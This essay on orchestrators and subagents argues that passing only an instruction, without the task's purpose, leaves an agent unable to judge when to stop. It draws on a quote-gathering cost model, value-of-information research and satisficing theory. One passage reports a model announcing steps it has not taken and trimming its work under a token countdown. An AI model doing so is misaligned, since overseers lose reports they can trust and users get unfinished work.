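# How the purpose of a task tells an agent when to stop, and what is lost when only the instruction is passed on

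## Instructions, purposes and the question of when to stop

Delegation means handing someone else a piece of work, which is usually part of a larger task. For example, a builder fitting out a kitchen asks an assistant to measure a doorway because a refrigerator has to go through it. Fitting out the kitchen is the parent task. Measuring the doorway is a subgoal, meaning work that is wanted only for what it contributes to the parent task. The purpose, or rationale, of a subgoal is what its result will be used for. The instruction "Measure the doorway" leaves out the purpose, but this does little harm in a kitchen, where the assistant can see the refrigerator.

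Software agents often can't see the whole task. They receive one part of it in writing and must decide from that text alone how much work to do on it.

### How a task becomes a set of briefs

A large language model is a program that produces text. An agent, in the current sense, is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a search or opens a file, reads the result, and chooses the next step. For large tasks, developers increasingly let one agent divide the work among others. The agent that divides the work is called the orchestrator (companies also call it the "lead agent", "root agent" or "supervisor"), and each agent that receives part of the work is called a subagent.

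Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent failed to find the answer with slow, sequential searches, but an orchestrator that split the request into tasks for subagents found it. OpenAI offers developers the same arrangement. In its example, three agents review a proposed change to a program, one looking for errors, another for security problems and the third for missing tests, and the root agent reconciles their findings into one review.

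The brief is everything that the delegating agent passes to the agent that does the work, and it is mostly ordinary prose. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface between orchestrator and subagent as "fundamentally a prompt" and warns that a correct description of the task therefore depends on how well the orchestrator writes. It contrasts this with conventional software, which would use a typed contract, a form with fixed fields that a machine can check. Prose has no such check, so an orchestrator that forgets to mention what the result is for gets no error message.

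A subagent normally sees only its brief. The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent dispatching "a fresh copy of itself", which starts from a fresh prompt. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that a subagent starts without the conversation so far or the files the main agent has already read. It works from a message in which the main agent summarises the task. Anthropic tells developers who build their own agents on the same software that this message must include any file path, error message or decision the subagent needs. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes the same default in LangChain's Deep Agents framework.

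This isolation is useful because it keeps the details of every side task out of the orchestrator's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. Bengre and Curme also want a subagent that reviews finished work to judge it without seeing the supervisor's diagnosis, which could anchor its judgement.

The rule has exceptions, and they have grown more common. Most subagents in Claude Code also load the project's standing instruction files, which may contain hints about what the project is for (Explore, the built-in agent for searching code, starts without them). Claude Code and Deep Agents also offer forks, which are subagents that inherit the whole conversation. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, report in the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* that its newer multi-agent mode copies the parent's history to subagents by default.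 The thread began when two machines with the same set-up, running 360 and 352 subagents, differed in their consumption by a factor of 2.6. The one that consumed more had been working in an old, long session. The users base that explanation on their reading of the source code, which one of them had Codex do, and not on a statement by OpenAI.

Some systems pass down selected context along with the subtask. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) breaks a task into a tree of subtasks. Each subtask's agent receives the original task, its own objective, the relevant descriptions from higher up the tree and summaries of the results it depends on. The template for subagents in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has slots for the assigned subtask, the original question, the available tools and a warning about the remaining budget.

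A designer or an orchestrator therefore chooses or allows a bare instruction, which states the task without its purpose. Isolation does not require it, because the purpose of a subgoal usually fits into a sentence, even though a whole conversation may run to many thousands of words. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 models, contains a template for such a sentence, with the larger task, the people it is for and what the output will enable them to do, followed by the request.

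A long brief can still leave out the purpose of the task. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. An orchestrator can supply all four without explaining what the result is for. Including the original question only partly fills this gap, because the subagent must still work out how its own result will contribute to the answer.

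In Claude Code, a subagent can start its own subagents by default, down to three layers below the main conversation. Each agent writes the next brief from what it knows, so if the first brief omits the purpose, later briefs can include only a guess at it.

### One instruction, three purposes

Suppose a firm is considering building a machine, and an orchestrator working on the project sends a subagent the instruction "find the market price of this part".

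The firm may want the price in order to check whether it can afford the part. A single catalogue listing far above or far below the firm's spending limit is enough to answer that. Ten more listings would shift the price estimate slightly without changing the answer. A longer search would be justified only if the price were close to the limit, and a subagent that has not been told the limit cannot tell whether it is.

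Or the price may go into a rough plan with other estimates, some of them little better than guesses. A middle value from a handful of listings is then enough, because the errors in the other estimates are so large that a more precise price would not noticeably improve the plan.

The third possibility is a binding bid. The firm will commit to delivering the machine at a stated price, and if the part costs more than it assumed, it pays the difference. Relying on one catalogue listing would be reckless, so it makes sense to ask several suppliers for written quotations that cover the right quantity, include delivery and state how long the price holds.

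The instruction and the part are the same in all three cases, but the sensible amount of work ranges from a single search to a long round of enquiries. Some of the difference is in the kind of price needed, since a list price can answer the question about affordability but only a quotation can properly support the bid. But even a subagent that fully understood what a market price is, and knew every place to look for one, would not know when to stop looking.

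### The claim

The stopping point of a subgoal is the amount of effort beyond which more work on it no longer helps the parent task enough to be worth doing. Working past that point is overshoot, and stopping before it is undershoot. The builder's assistant overshoots by measuring the doorway five times to the nearest millimetre when the refrigerator clears it by a hand's width. A walker undershoots by only glancing out of the window to check the weather before a two-day trip in the mountains.

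Both errors are hard for the orchestrator to detect because it usually receives only the subagent's final message. Unless that message explains where a price came from, a price taken from one listing looks much like one based on twelve quotations. Overshoot then shows up as a larger bill or a delay, while undershoot may go unnoticed until the firm has won the bid and ordered the part.

The claim has two parts, the first of which is that the purpose of a task determines when to stop. The effort that further work would take and the results so far also matter, but they do not settle the question without the purpose. Someone who knows that another quotation would take an hour cannot decide whether to spend the hour without knowing what the quotations are for. Satisficing, the policy of taking the first adequate result, is not enough either, because somebody still has to say what is adequate.

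The other part of the claim is that the instruction alone often doesn't determine when to stop. Some instructions do have a clear end. A list of board members is finished when every seat has a name, though how carefully to check the names is again left open. The task of making a failing test pass is finished when the test passes. But instructions to find, research, review or improve something rarely have a clear end, and orchestrators delegate a lot of this work.

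An argument with a worked example can largely settle whether a task's purpose determines when to stop, since that question is about what makes effort worthwhile. Evidence is needed to show whether the instruction alone leaves the stopping point open in practice, because agents may be able to infer what it doesn't state.

### Three doubts

It is much harder to infer a purpose reliably from an instruction than an instruction from a purpose. A competent agent may still guess the purpose, as people often do, from clues such as the wording of the brief, the project's files and what firms generally do with prices. Anthropic's guide to the Claude 4 models gives a small example of the difference. The less effective prompt forbids ellipses, while the more effective one explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. A model given that explanation can work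 out the ban on ellipses and could extend it to other marks that can't be pronounced. If it had only the ban, it would have to guess whether the reason was a speech engine, a publisher's house style or a user's dislike of ellipses.

In its newer guide, Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Fable 5 "tends to perform better" when it understands the intent behind a request than when it has to infer it. This is a developer's advice about its own product, given without figures. It also partly supports the doubt, because a model that does somewhat worse when it infers the intent may still guess well enough for most work. How often the model guesses right and how much harm a wrong guess does matter more here than whether it can guess at all.

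A good stopping rule does not always make the purpose unnecessary. A stopping rule is an explicit condition, written into the brief or enforced by software, under which work ends. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a code-exploration subagent whose prompt contains several of these rules to guard against over-exploration. The subagent must stop when the evidence is clear, when progress stalls, and immediately if it finds itself reading the same file again. The rule about re-reading works whatever the result is for, because looping helps no parent task. But the subagent needs to know the purpose to judge whether the evidence is clear, since evidence that is clear enough for a rough plan may be far from clear enough for a bid.

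Claude Code has a neater version, in which the main agent gives the Explore subagent a thoroughness level (quick, medium or very thorough). An orchestrator that asks for a quick search has presumably considered what the result is for, so the purpose shapes the search even though the subagent is never told it. If orchestrators can do this reliably, the claim remains true but matters much less in practice, because only the agent that sets the level needs to know the purpose. The weakness is that the orchestrator picks the level before the search begins, when neither agent knows how close the first price will be to the firm's limit.

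A last doubt is that an agent that knows the purpose of its task may still stop at the wrong time. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 can stop too late or too early. On routine work at higher effort settings, which favor quality over speed and cost, the model can gather context and deliberate "beyond what the task needs". Deep into a long session, it occasionally ends its turn by announcing a step that it has not taken. In very long sessions it sometimes trims its own work, most often when the surrounding software displays a countdown of its remaining tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic's remedies for the early stops are to remind the model to finish the work, hide the countdown, or assure the model that plenty of room remains. None of these remedies involves explaining what the work is for. If a countdown can make an agent cut its work short, a sentence about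 the binding bid may not be enough to keep it going.

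## How the purpose fixes the amount of effort

Suppliers ask different prices for the same machine part, so a few quotes give only an estimate of what the firm will pay. Each further quote improves the estimate but takes effort to gather. A short calculation with illustrative figures shows how the purpose fixes the number of quotes worth gathering.

### Weighing errors against quotes

Suppose that quotes scatter around the true price with a standard deviation, s, of 20 euros, so a typical quote is roughly 20 euros too high or too low. Gathering a quote costs c = 1 euro. The subagent collects n independent quotes and reports their average. High and low quotes partly cancel out, so the expected squared error of the average is s²/n, which is 400 for one quote, 100 for four and 25 for sixteen. Halving the typical error takes four times as many quotes.

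Let an error cost the firm k euros times the square of its size. Small errors then do little harm, and an error twice as large does four times as much. For a rough plan k might be 0.01, so that being wrong by 10 euros costs 1 euro. For a binding bid to supply many machines k might be 1, and the same mistake costs 100 euros. The expected total cost of gathering n quotes is

k·s²/n + c·n

The first term is the expected cost of errors, which falls as the quotes accumulate, and the second is the cost of gathering them. The sum is lowest where the rate at which another quote reduces the first term, k·s²/n², equals c. Solving for n gives

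n* = s·√(k/c)

With these figures, n* is 2 for the plan and 20 for the bid.

Considering one quote at a time gives the same numbers. The marginal value of a quote is what it adds to the parent task, here the saving in expected errors. The second quote saves the plan 2 euros, but the third saves only 0.67 euros and costs 1. For the bid, the twentieth quote saves 1.05 euros and the twenty-first saves 0.95. Each quote is worth less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. The agent can therefore stop when the next quote would save less than it costs, because every later quote would too.

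The subagent can estimate s from how much the quotes differ, and c from the time or money each quote takes. It can get k only from the purpose, and a hundredfold difference in k makes a tenfold difference in the number of quotes. The firm could also pass k on as a target for precision, such as a typical error below 4.5 euros for the bid.

The model holds the kind of quote fixed, although a bid calls for firmer quotes than a plan does, and it counts an unnecessary quote only as a waste of 1 euro, although extra effort can also do damage. In the model, though, gathering twice as many quotes as n*, or half as many, raises the total cost by only 25 percent. Because n* depends on the square root of k, a subagent that misjudges k by a factor of four gets the number of quotes wrong by only a factor of two. A phrase like "for a rough plan" is therefore usually enough, and nobody has to calculate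 k.

### What the bare instruction costs

Now suppose the subagent receives only the instruction to find the price. It knows that plans and bids are equally likely, but not which of them this price is for. Its best option is to gather 14 quotes, which minimises the average of the two costs.

| Quotes gathered | Total cost if for a plan (euros) | Total cost if for a bid (euros) | Average (euros) |
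|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 401.0 | 203.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 202.0 | 103.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 85.0 | 45.4 |
| 14 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 28.4 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 |

A subagent that knew the purpose would gather 2 quotes for a plan and 20 for a bid, at an average cost of 22 euros. Given only the instruction, it gathers 14 for either task, and the average cost rises to 28.4 euros. On a plan, the 12 extra quotes more than triple the cost, while gathering 6 too few for a bid adds only 2.6 euros.

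The extra cost has a general formula. If E[ ] stands for the average over the possible purposes, it is

2s·√c·(√E[k] − E[√k])

The square root of an average is never smaller than the average of the square roots, so this gap is never negative. It is zero only when k can take just one value. The instruction therefore settles when to stop if it leaves only one plausible purpose, or several that make errors equally harmful. In a firm that only wants prices for bids, "find the market price of this part" is enough for an agent to know when to stop.

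A subagent that can guess the purpose fairly well falls between these cases. If 19 out of 20 requests are for bids, it should gather about 20 quotes every time, and not knowing the purpose adds less than 1 euro to an average cost of 38. If 19 out of 20 are for plans, its best choice without knowing the purpose is 5 quotes. The average cost then rises from 5.8 euros to 9.8, and the occasional bid costs 85 euros instead of 40. Good guessing therefore removes most of the loss when the more demanding purpose is common, but much less when it is rare. These figures assume the subagent knows how common each purpose is, and it does worse if it is wrong about that.

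### Information that cannot change the decision

The affordability check needs a different calculation because its answer is yes or no. Say the firm's limit is 100 euros and the first quotes are near 160. A single quote at 160 is three standard deviations above the limit. After two, the chance that the true price is within the limit is about 1 in 90,000, if the quotes follow a bell curve and the firm had no prior idea of the price. Eighteen more quotes would almost certainly not change the answer. The economics paper *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) states that information that does not affect a choice has no instrumental value, meaning value as a means to something else.

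The principle applies to thinking as well as searching. *Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) treats each step of a program's reasoning as an action that takes time and may bring a benefit. A step is worth taking if it is likely enough to lead to a better choice. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a set of notes on a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, says a program should not compute when the time needed outweighs the benefit or when the computation can make no difference. The third quote falls under the first case for the rough plan and under the second for the affordability check.

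Decision theorists measure what is at stake with the value of perfect information, an idea that goes back to Ronald Howard in 1966. It is how much a decision would improve, on average, if the truth were known beforehand. Real evidence can't be worth more than that. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) uses this limit to show that, if every step costs the same, the expected number of steps under the best policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. By the same reasoning, a subagent that has one quote for the rough plan should expect to gather at most four more, since knowing the price exactly would save the plan only 4 euros.

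The ceiling applies to the average over many runs, and a single run may rightly go past it. Hay and colleagues give the example of a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can try out the uncertain option in simulation. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal, the agent knows exactly what it knew at the start. If the first trial was worth doing, the next one is too, however many the agent has already done. Very long runs are rare, but no fixed cap on the number of trials is right in every case.

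A theory that measures information but leaves out purpose can predict effort only after someone has defined an acceptable answer. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, estimates the effort a task will need by dividing the information required to identify a solution by the information gained per action, then multiplying by the effort each action takes. Lutati tested the estimate on puzzles in which a program must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Across 750 random puzzles, the predicted effort never exceeded the actual effort. Whether a coloring is valid doesn't depend on its purpose. When the task is to find the price of a part, however, an acceptable answer is one within some margin of error. Lutati's framework predicts less work for a wider margin, but the margin has to come from the purpose.

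A stopping rule that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, point out that the usual rules in document-review software end a review once it has found a set share of the relevant documents, known as the recall target. The target comes from litigation, where it makes sense because a party may have to find and hand over the relevant documents. Someone who searches for prior art (earlier publications that already describe an invention) before deciding whether to file a patent application needs only one such document, and finding thirty more would not change the decision.

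In place of the recall target, Fletcher and Stevenson have the reader continue only if

chance that the next document matters × value of perfect information > cost of reading it

Both sides of the comparison must be in the same unit. In their illustration, reading a document costs £5 in analyst time, and a relevant document is worth £200 in avoided litigation. On those figures alone, reading is worthwhile as long as the next document has more than a 1 in 40 chance of being relevant. The full rule replaces the £200 with the value of perfect information, which shrinks as the decision becomes clearer.

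They tested the rule on 1,000 patent searches, half of them with prior art to find. In one setting, overlooking prior art counted as a loss equal to the effort of reading 200 documents. The simplest version of the rule read 3.4 documents on average and led to the right decision in 89 percent of cases. A method that certifies a recall target read 2,148 documents and led to the right decision every time, but the reading effort was several times greater than the value of the decisions. A fixed budget of 100 documents led to the right decision in 96 percent of cases, but it also did worse than the new rule once reading effort was subtracted. The experiment included no fixed budgets below 100, so always reading the first five documents might have done just as well.

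The rule also has a flaw that makes it stop too early in patent searches. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that prior art exists or doesn't, and would file the application if she stopped now. If prior art exists, the next document has a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and finding it would save £1,000. Reading that document is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.1 × £1,000, or £50. Fletcher and Stevenson's formula gives only £25 because it counts the chance that there is nothing to find twice, once in the 5 percent chance of a find and again in the £500 value of perfect information. Under a corrected rule, the analyst would read more than three documents but still far fewer than 2,148, because the ceiling from Hay and colleagues is 100 documents on average in this example.

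### Other uses for the same effort

So far we have assumed that each quote costs 1 euro, whatever else the firm is doing. In practice, the parts of a task often share a limited amount of time or money. The cost of a quote is then its opportunity cost, which is what the same time or money would have achieved elsewhere in the parent task.

Suppose one subagent is pricing a part for a bid, another is pricing a different part for a rough plan, and the orchestrator can allow 11 quotes in total. The best split is 10 for the bid and 1 for the plan, where the expected cost of errors is 40 euros for the bid and 4 for the plan. An almost even split, with 6 for the bid and 5 for the plan, would raise the total from 44 euros to 67.5. At the best split, extra quotes would reduce the cost of errors at the same rate for both tasks, 4 euros per quote. The orchestrator could get the same split by charging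 each subagent 4 euros a quote and letting it decide how many to get. The bid subagent would choose 20·√(1/4) = 10, and the plan subagent would choose 20·√(0.01/4) = 1.

If the other subagent were also working on a bid, each should get 5 or 6 quotes. The right number for the first bid is 20 when quotes are plentiful, 10 when it shares them with a plan, and 5 or 6 when it shares them with another bid, though its instruction and purpose are the same in all three cases. A subagent cannot work out the right number from its own brief alone, even if the brief explains perfectly what the price is for. It also needs to know how much the same effort would help other tasks. The orchestrator can pass that on as a single figure without describing the other tasks, but it has to understand all their purposes to work out the figure.

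The ecologist Eric Charnov found a rule of this kind for animals in 1976. His marginal value theorem describes a predator that feeds in separate patches. Food becomes harder to find as the predator depletes a patch, and moving to the next patch takes time. To catch the most over the long run, the predator should leave when its capture rate in the patch falls to the average for the whole habitat. The same half-empty patch can therefore be worth staying in when the habitat is poor but not when it is rich. An animal can learn the average by visiting many patches, but a subagent that starts afresh with each brief has no such experience.

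Computer scientists have applied similar reasoning to programs that divide a problem into parts. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, used the expected value of computation to control how much effort a program put into a subproblem before it acted or turned to another problem. They tried this in a high-stakes area of medicine.

A recent version concerns the tools that a language-model agent receives. More tools make it likelier that the agent has what it needs, but they also take up context, cost money and expose more private data. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, study how far the harness, the software around the model, should go down a ranked list of tools. They prove that, if the choice is between stopping now and adding exactly one more tool, the harness should add it only if

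expected gain in task value ÷ cost of the tool ≥ λ

where λ is the price of a unit of cost, measured in task value. It plays the same part as the 4 euros per quote.

Many systems rank tools by relevance. Feng and colleagues show that when tools differ in cost, accepting every tool above some relevance score cannot replace the test. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the value of the task and costs 3 units, while another adds 0.4 and costs 1 unit. The first adds 0.2 per unit of cost and the second adds 0.4. If λ is 0.3, the harness should include only the second tool, but any cut-off on value alone that admits the second also admits the first. When all tools cost the same, this problem disappears, and a well-chosen cut-off does nearly as well as more elaborate methods.

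A second result from Feng and colleagues is that an agent can know exactly how likely it is to have enough already and still not know whether to stop. It also needs to know how much continuing would raise that likelihood. Two agents may each have a 60 percent chance of holding every tool they need. If the next tool would raise that chance to 95 percent for one of them and leave it unchanged for the other, only the first should consider getting it.

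### When the next step looks worthless

Judging each step by what it adds works for the plan and the bid because each quote is worth less than the one before. It fails if the firm's rules require three written quotes before anyone may approve a bid, because the first two are then worth nothing until the third arrives. A subagent that asked only whether the next quote was worth the effort would not request any. For a rough plan, two of those quotes would be enough. The purpose therefore affects how serious an error is and can also determine whether half-finished work has any value.

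Feng and colleagues build this possibility into their main measure, which gives a set of tools full value if it contains everything the task requires and no value otherwise. The next tool is therefore worth only its chance of completing the set. If a task worth 1 needs three tools and each tool subtracts 0.1, adding all three yields a net gain of 0.7, although the first and second each look like a loss. To keep their system from stopping before it added any tools, the researchers trained it to compare stopping now with the best result available from any longer list.

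They tested the system on 67 retail customer-service tasks. On a scale where a completed task is worth 1 before costs, it scored 0.40 on average, against 0.35 for a rule that stops once the tools already chosen are probably sufficient. Choosing the best cut-off for each task in hindsight would have scored 0.51. The value-per-cost test, applied tool by tool with relevance scores in place of true values, scored 0.06 to 0.07 below the trained system. The test's failure to look ahead may not be the only reason, since relevance scores are not proper estimates of value. Live runs suggest the all-or-nothing assumption is a fair approximation. Agents with exactly the required tools completed 67 percent of the tasks, and removing one required tool cut that to 24 percent.

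Breakthroughs can also come late when the purpose is a yes-or-no decision. In the affordability check, suppose that four quotes average 110 euros and the limit is still 100. The firm needs twenty of the parts. If it goes ahead, it gains or loses the difference between the limit and the true price on each part. On present evidence it would drop the project. A fifth quote has only about a 1 in 80 chance of pulling the average below 100, so its expected benefit is about 0.40 euros, less than the 1 euro it costs. But four more quotes together have an expected benefit of about 5 euros and cost 4. A subagent will therefore stop if it considers only the next quote, but continue if it considers the next four together.

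Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the general effect in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains that they showed the value of information may not have diminishing returns, and that a first small amount may be worth nothing at the margin. A little evidence moves an opinion only a little, so the decision stays the same unless the opinion was already close to the point where the decision would change. Otherwise, changing the decision may take several pieces of evidence, none of them useful alone.

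In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald valued each step of a game-playing program's search as if it were the last, though they showed that this assumption is untenable in general. Their program for the board game Othello still soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. A rule based on a false assumption can therefore prevent a lot of wasted search, at least when the usual alternative is to search without weighing the effort at all.

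When such a rule errs, it stops too early. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), thinking one step ahead is optimal when returns diminish but leads to too little deliberation when they don't. Hay and colleagues explain that changing one's mind about what to do often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another step, the best policy would continue too. A recommendation to stop is therefore less reliable than a recommendation to continue, but it becomes conclusive if the rule would still recommend stopping after every result that further work could bring. The proofs assume that the agent correctly judges probabilities and the resources each step uses, and experiments are needed to show whether real agents do.

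Judging work in batches is a simple remedy, and Fletcher and Stevenson tested it on medical reviews. The reviewer had to decide whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75 percent of cases, and each usable study shifted the estimate a little. When adopting the diagnostic test required strong evidence, judging documents in batches led to the right decision 94 percent of the time, against 90 percent for judging them one at a time. Both methods required reading just over 460 documents on average, so batching helped by continuing the reading in the right cases, not by increasing it overall. The experiment covered only 68 decisions, so the difference comes to three. When weak evidence was enough, reading the first 100 documents gave a better balance of benefit and cost than either method.

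The same irregularity makes it harder to divide a budget. The 11 quotes had a clear best split because returns diminished in both tasks. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds that when an agent must choose the best of many identical alternatives with a limited number of measurements, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure them all equally. An orchestrator comparing twenty similar suppliers, with money for only twenty test orders, may do better to test five suppliers four times each, because one order from each of the twenty might leave it with too little evidence to prefer any of them.

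## Where a "good enough" level comes from

An agent can calculate how many quotes to gather only if it can estimate how much quotes vary and what an error would cost. Shoppers rarely have these figures, so they decide what would be acceptable and stop looking when they find it.

Herbert Simon built a theory on this habit in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists of the time described a person who ranks every possible outcome, knows how likely each one is and picks the option with the best prospects. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can do this when a choice is at all complicated.

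### Taking the first satisfactory option

In the simplest version of the theory, an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Simon imagines someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. That amount is the seller's aspiration level, the point at which a result counts as good enough. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, though $25,000 is better. A seller who accepts $16,000 isn't turning down $25,000, because nobody has offered it yet.

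Looking for a satisfactory result can save a great deal of work. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When Simon looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions. The rules of chess supply the aspiration level here, because they count every win the same, so a player who finds a forced checkmate has no need to look for a second one.

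The word "satisfice" comes from a paper that Simon published the following year, about an imaginary animal whose only need is food. It rests when it has eaten, wanders at random when it is hungry, and heads for food as soon as it sees some. An animal this simple has a good chance of surviving if food is common enough, given how far it can see and how long it can go without eating. It never has to compare one meal with another. How much food is enough depends on how fast its body uses energy, so its "good enough" level also comes from what the food is for.

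### What the search can and cannot teach

A house seller has no such fixed need, and Simon instead offers a "vague principle" that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A search that keeps failing eventually ends because the level drops until something meets it. The searcher can also respond to failure by widening the search, and Simon calls an organism persistent if it relies more on this than on lowering the level. Someone who could measure both the benefits and the search costs in money could work out the best degree of persistence, but Simon thinks people and animals generally can't.

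Suppose a subagent pricing a machine part starts by looking for a written quotation, but the suppliers are slow to reply. After a few failures its "good enough" level drops, and it accepts a catalogue listing. That is the right adjustment if the price is for a rough plan, but for a binding bid the subagent should try more suppliers or report that it has no quotation. The suppliers are equally slow in both cases, so the subagent can't tell from the search which case it is in. If quotations come in easily, the level rises, and the subagent may go on to collect delivery terms and volume discounts that a rough plan doesn't need. An agent learns from experience what it can get and how much effort that takes, but not how much the parent task needs.

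Simon recognises that the method works only if someone can set the level "reasonably", and an appendix to the paper derives the best level for the house seller. Each day, the seller should refuse any offer below the average price they can expect if they wait and follow the same policy on the remaining days.

Suppose a seller must sell by a certain date and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day the seller must take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should accept only offers above $15,000. Half the offers are above that level, and those average $17,500. If the offer is lower, the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average. With two days left, the seller can therefore expect $16,250 on average, and should accept only offers above that amount the day before. The same calculation gives the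 level for each earlier day. With ten offers to come, the seller should accept the first only if it is above about $18,500.

An offer of $17,000 is good enough for a seller with three days left but too low for one with ten, even though both face the same buyers. The deadline comes from the reason for selling, such as a loan falling due or a job starting in another city.

Simon also points out that setting the level takes far more information than using it. The seller needs nearly complete knowledge of the likely offers to set it, but only has to compare each offer with it to use it. This is convenient for delegation, because an orchestrator that knows the purpose can set a level for the subagent to apply. A seller without that knowledge can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, which Simon considers good enough for many practical purposes. The seller can learn about the market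 from the offers, but not when the loan falls due. If someone else is handling the sale, the owner has to tell them that date.

### A wider goal with other uses for the effort

In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz argues that whether it is rational to satisfice, or settle for a satisfactory option, depends on how goals fit inside one another. A person may want better clothes to improve their appearance, a better appearance to get a promotion, and the promotion to advance their career. Someone who wants their life as a whole to go as well as possible should not look for the best of everything, since time spent on clothes is taken from health, work or children. Satisficing on the narrower goal is rational because the effort can serve the wider goal in other ways.

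House hunters can limit how much they put into their search by looking for a month and taking the best house they have seen. They can also limit how much they demand from it by taking the first house that meets their aspiration level. Schmidtz recommends using both limits. People with only a time limit would search for the whole month even if they found an acceptable house in the first week. With an aspiration level too, they could stop then and use the other three weeks for something else.

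Which limit works better depends on what the searcher knows. Someone who knows exactly what they want can stop as soon as they find it, but someone with only a vague idea does better to look around for a fixed time and then choose. Schmidtz tells of a colleague who listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had 85 percent of them. The first house he saw did, so he bought it. The method worked because he had already turned his reasons for wanting a house into a list. An orchestrator that can list what it needs from a price can pass that list to its subagent, which can then stop at the first price that fits.

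What counts as good enough also depends on what is at stake. The difference between an adequate toothpaste and the best one is so small that finding the best is a waste of time. Working out exactly when to stop looking would also be a waste, because it requires gathering information about the chance of finding a better brand. At some point a person has to settle for a rough limit. Similarly, an orchestrator could easily spend more effort calculating the ideal level for a minor lookup than the subagent would waste without one.

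Schmidtz adds that people can set limits of this kind only from the perspective of the wider goal. The buyer allows a month for the search because of everything else they want to do, not because of anything about houses. A person absorbed in house hunting can step back and remember those other plans, but a subagent given only the instruction doesn't know the wider goal.

Aristotle made a similar point in the first book of the *Politics*, where he compares managing a household with making money. Every art pursues its end without limit, but the end limits the means. A doctor wants the patient to be as healthy as possible, and so gives only as much of a drug as that requires. A household needs property in order to live well, so some amount of property is enough. Aristotle thought many people made the mistake of treating wealth as the end itself, and for them no amount is enough. A bare instruction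 can lead to the same mistake because it presents a means as though it were an end. An agent that knows only that it should "find the market price" has no natural point at which to stop, just as a person whose only aim is to get rich has none.

The parent task is usually also a means to something else. The firm wants the machine for its business, and Aristotle's doctor has other patients. In a later chapter, *Choosing Ends* (2008), Schmidtz explains that we criticise the choice of a means by asking whether it helps to secure a further end. We can keep asking this until we reach a final end, which needs a different kind of justification. The subagent normally needs to know only one or two steps up the chain. It needs to know about the bid, but not the firm's reasons for being in business.

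Knowing the purpose doesn't always tell an agent when to stop. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting another day is always worthwhile. No day is the best day to drink it, yet never drinking it is plainly a mistake. The immortal should pick a date, such as New Year's Eve, and keep to it. An agent told to keep improving a report faces a similar problem if each revision makes it slightly better. The problem is solved if someone will read the report at a meeting on Thursday, but if nobody has set a date, the purpose alone won't provide one.

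### Choosing less than the best for its own sake

The philosopher Michael Slote defends a bolder view in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He argues that it can be rational to take less than the best even when doing so gains nothing. In one of his examples, a house seller accepts the first good price, although waiting a few more days would involve no cost or risk. The seller isn't anxious or in a hurry, and doesn't want more than a good price. In another, a woman wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother but has no wish to become the best lawyer she could be, and she isn't saving her energy for anything else.

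It is hard to find an example that involves no further purpose. Metapsychology's review of the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* describes Kate, who declines chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. She may want to get back to work, in which case she isn't giving up the pleasure for nothing. Schmidtz suspects that Slote's house seller looks reasonable for a similar reason. Turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, and we can't help sensing that risk even when we are told to assume there is none.

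Philip Pettit raised the main objection in a 1984 article, and Schmidtz illustrates it with two simultaneous offers for a house, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. Both are satisfactory, so that can't be a reason to choose the lower one, but whatever makes the higher offer better is a reason to choose it. Slote replies that rational people don't need a reason for every choice, as when someone grabs a blouse from a closet full of similar ones. Schmidtz thinks it may well be rational for her to spend no time choosing, but the reason is that she has a train to catch. If she saw that one blouse was clearly better and deliberately took a worse one, having a train to catch would not excuse her.

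Michael Byron, who edited *Satisficing and Maximizing*, has raised a different objection. If satisficing is rational only because it best serves a wider goal, it seems to be a form of optimising. *We Are Optimizers* distinguishes an instrumental satisficer, who stops early because the time saved has better uses, from a genuine satisficer, who would stop even if the time had no other use. The paper argues that the usual arguments for genuine satisficing fail.

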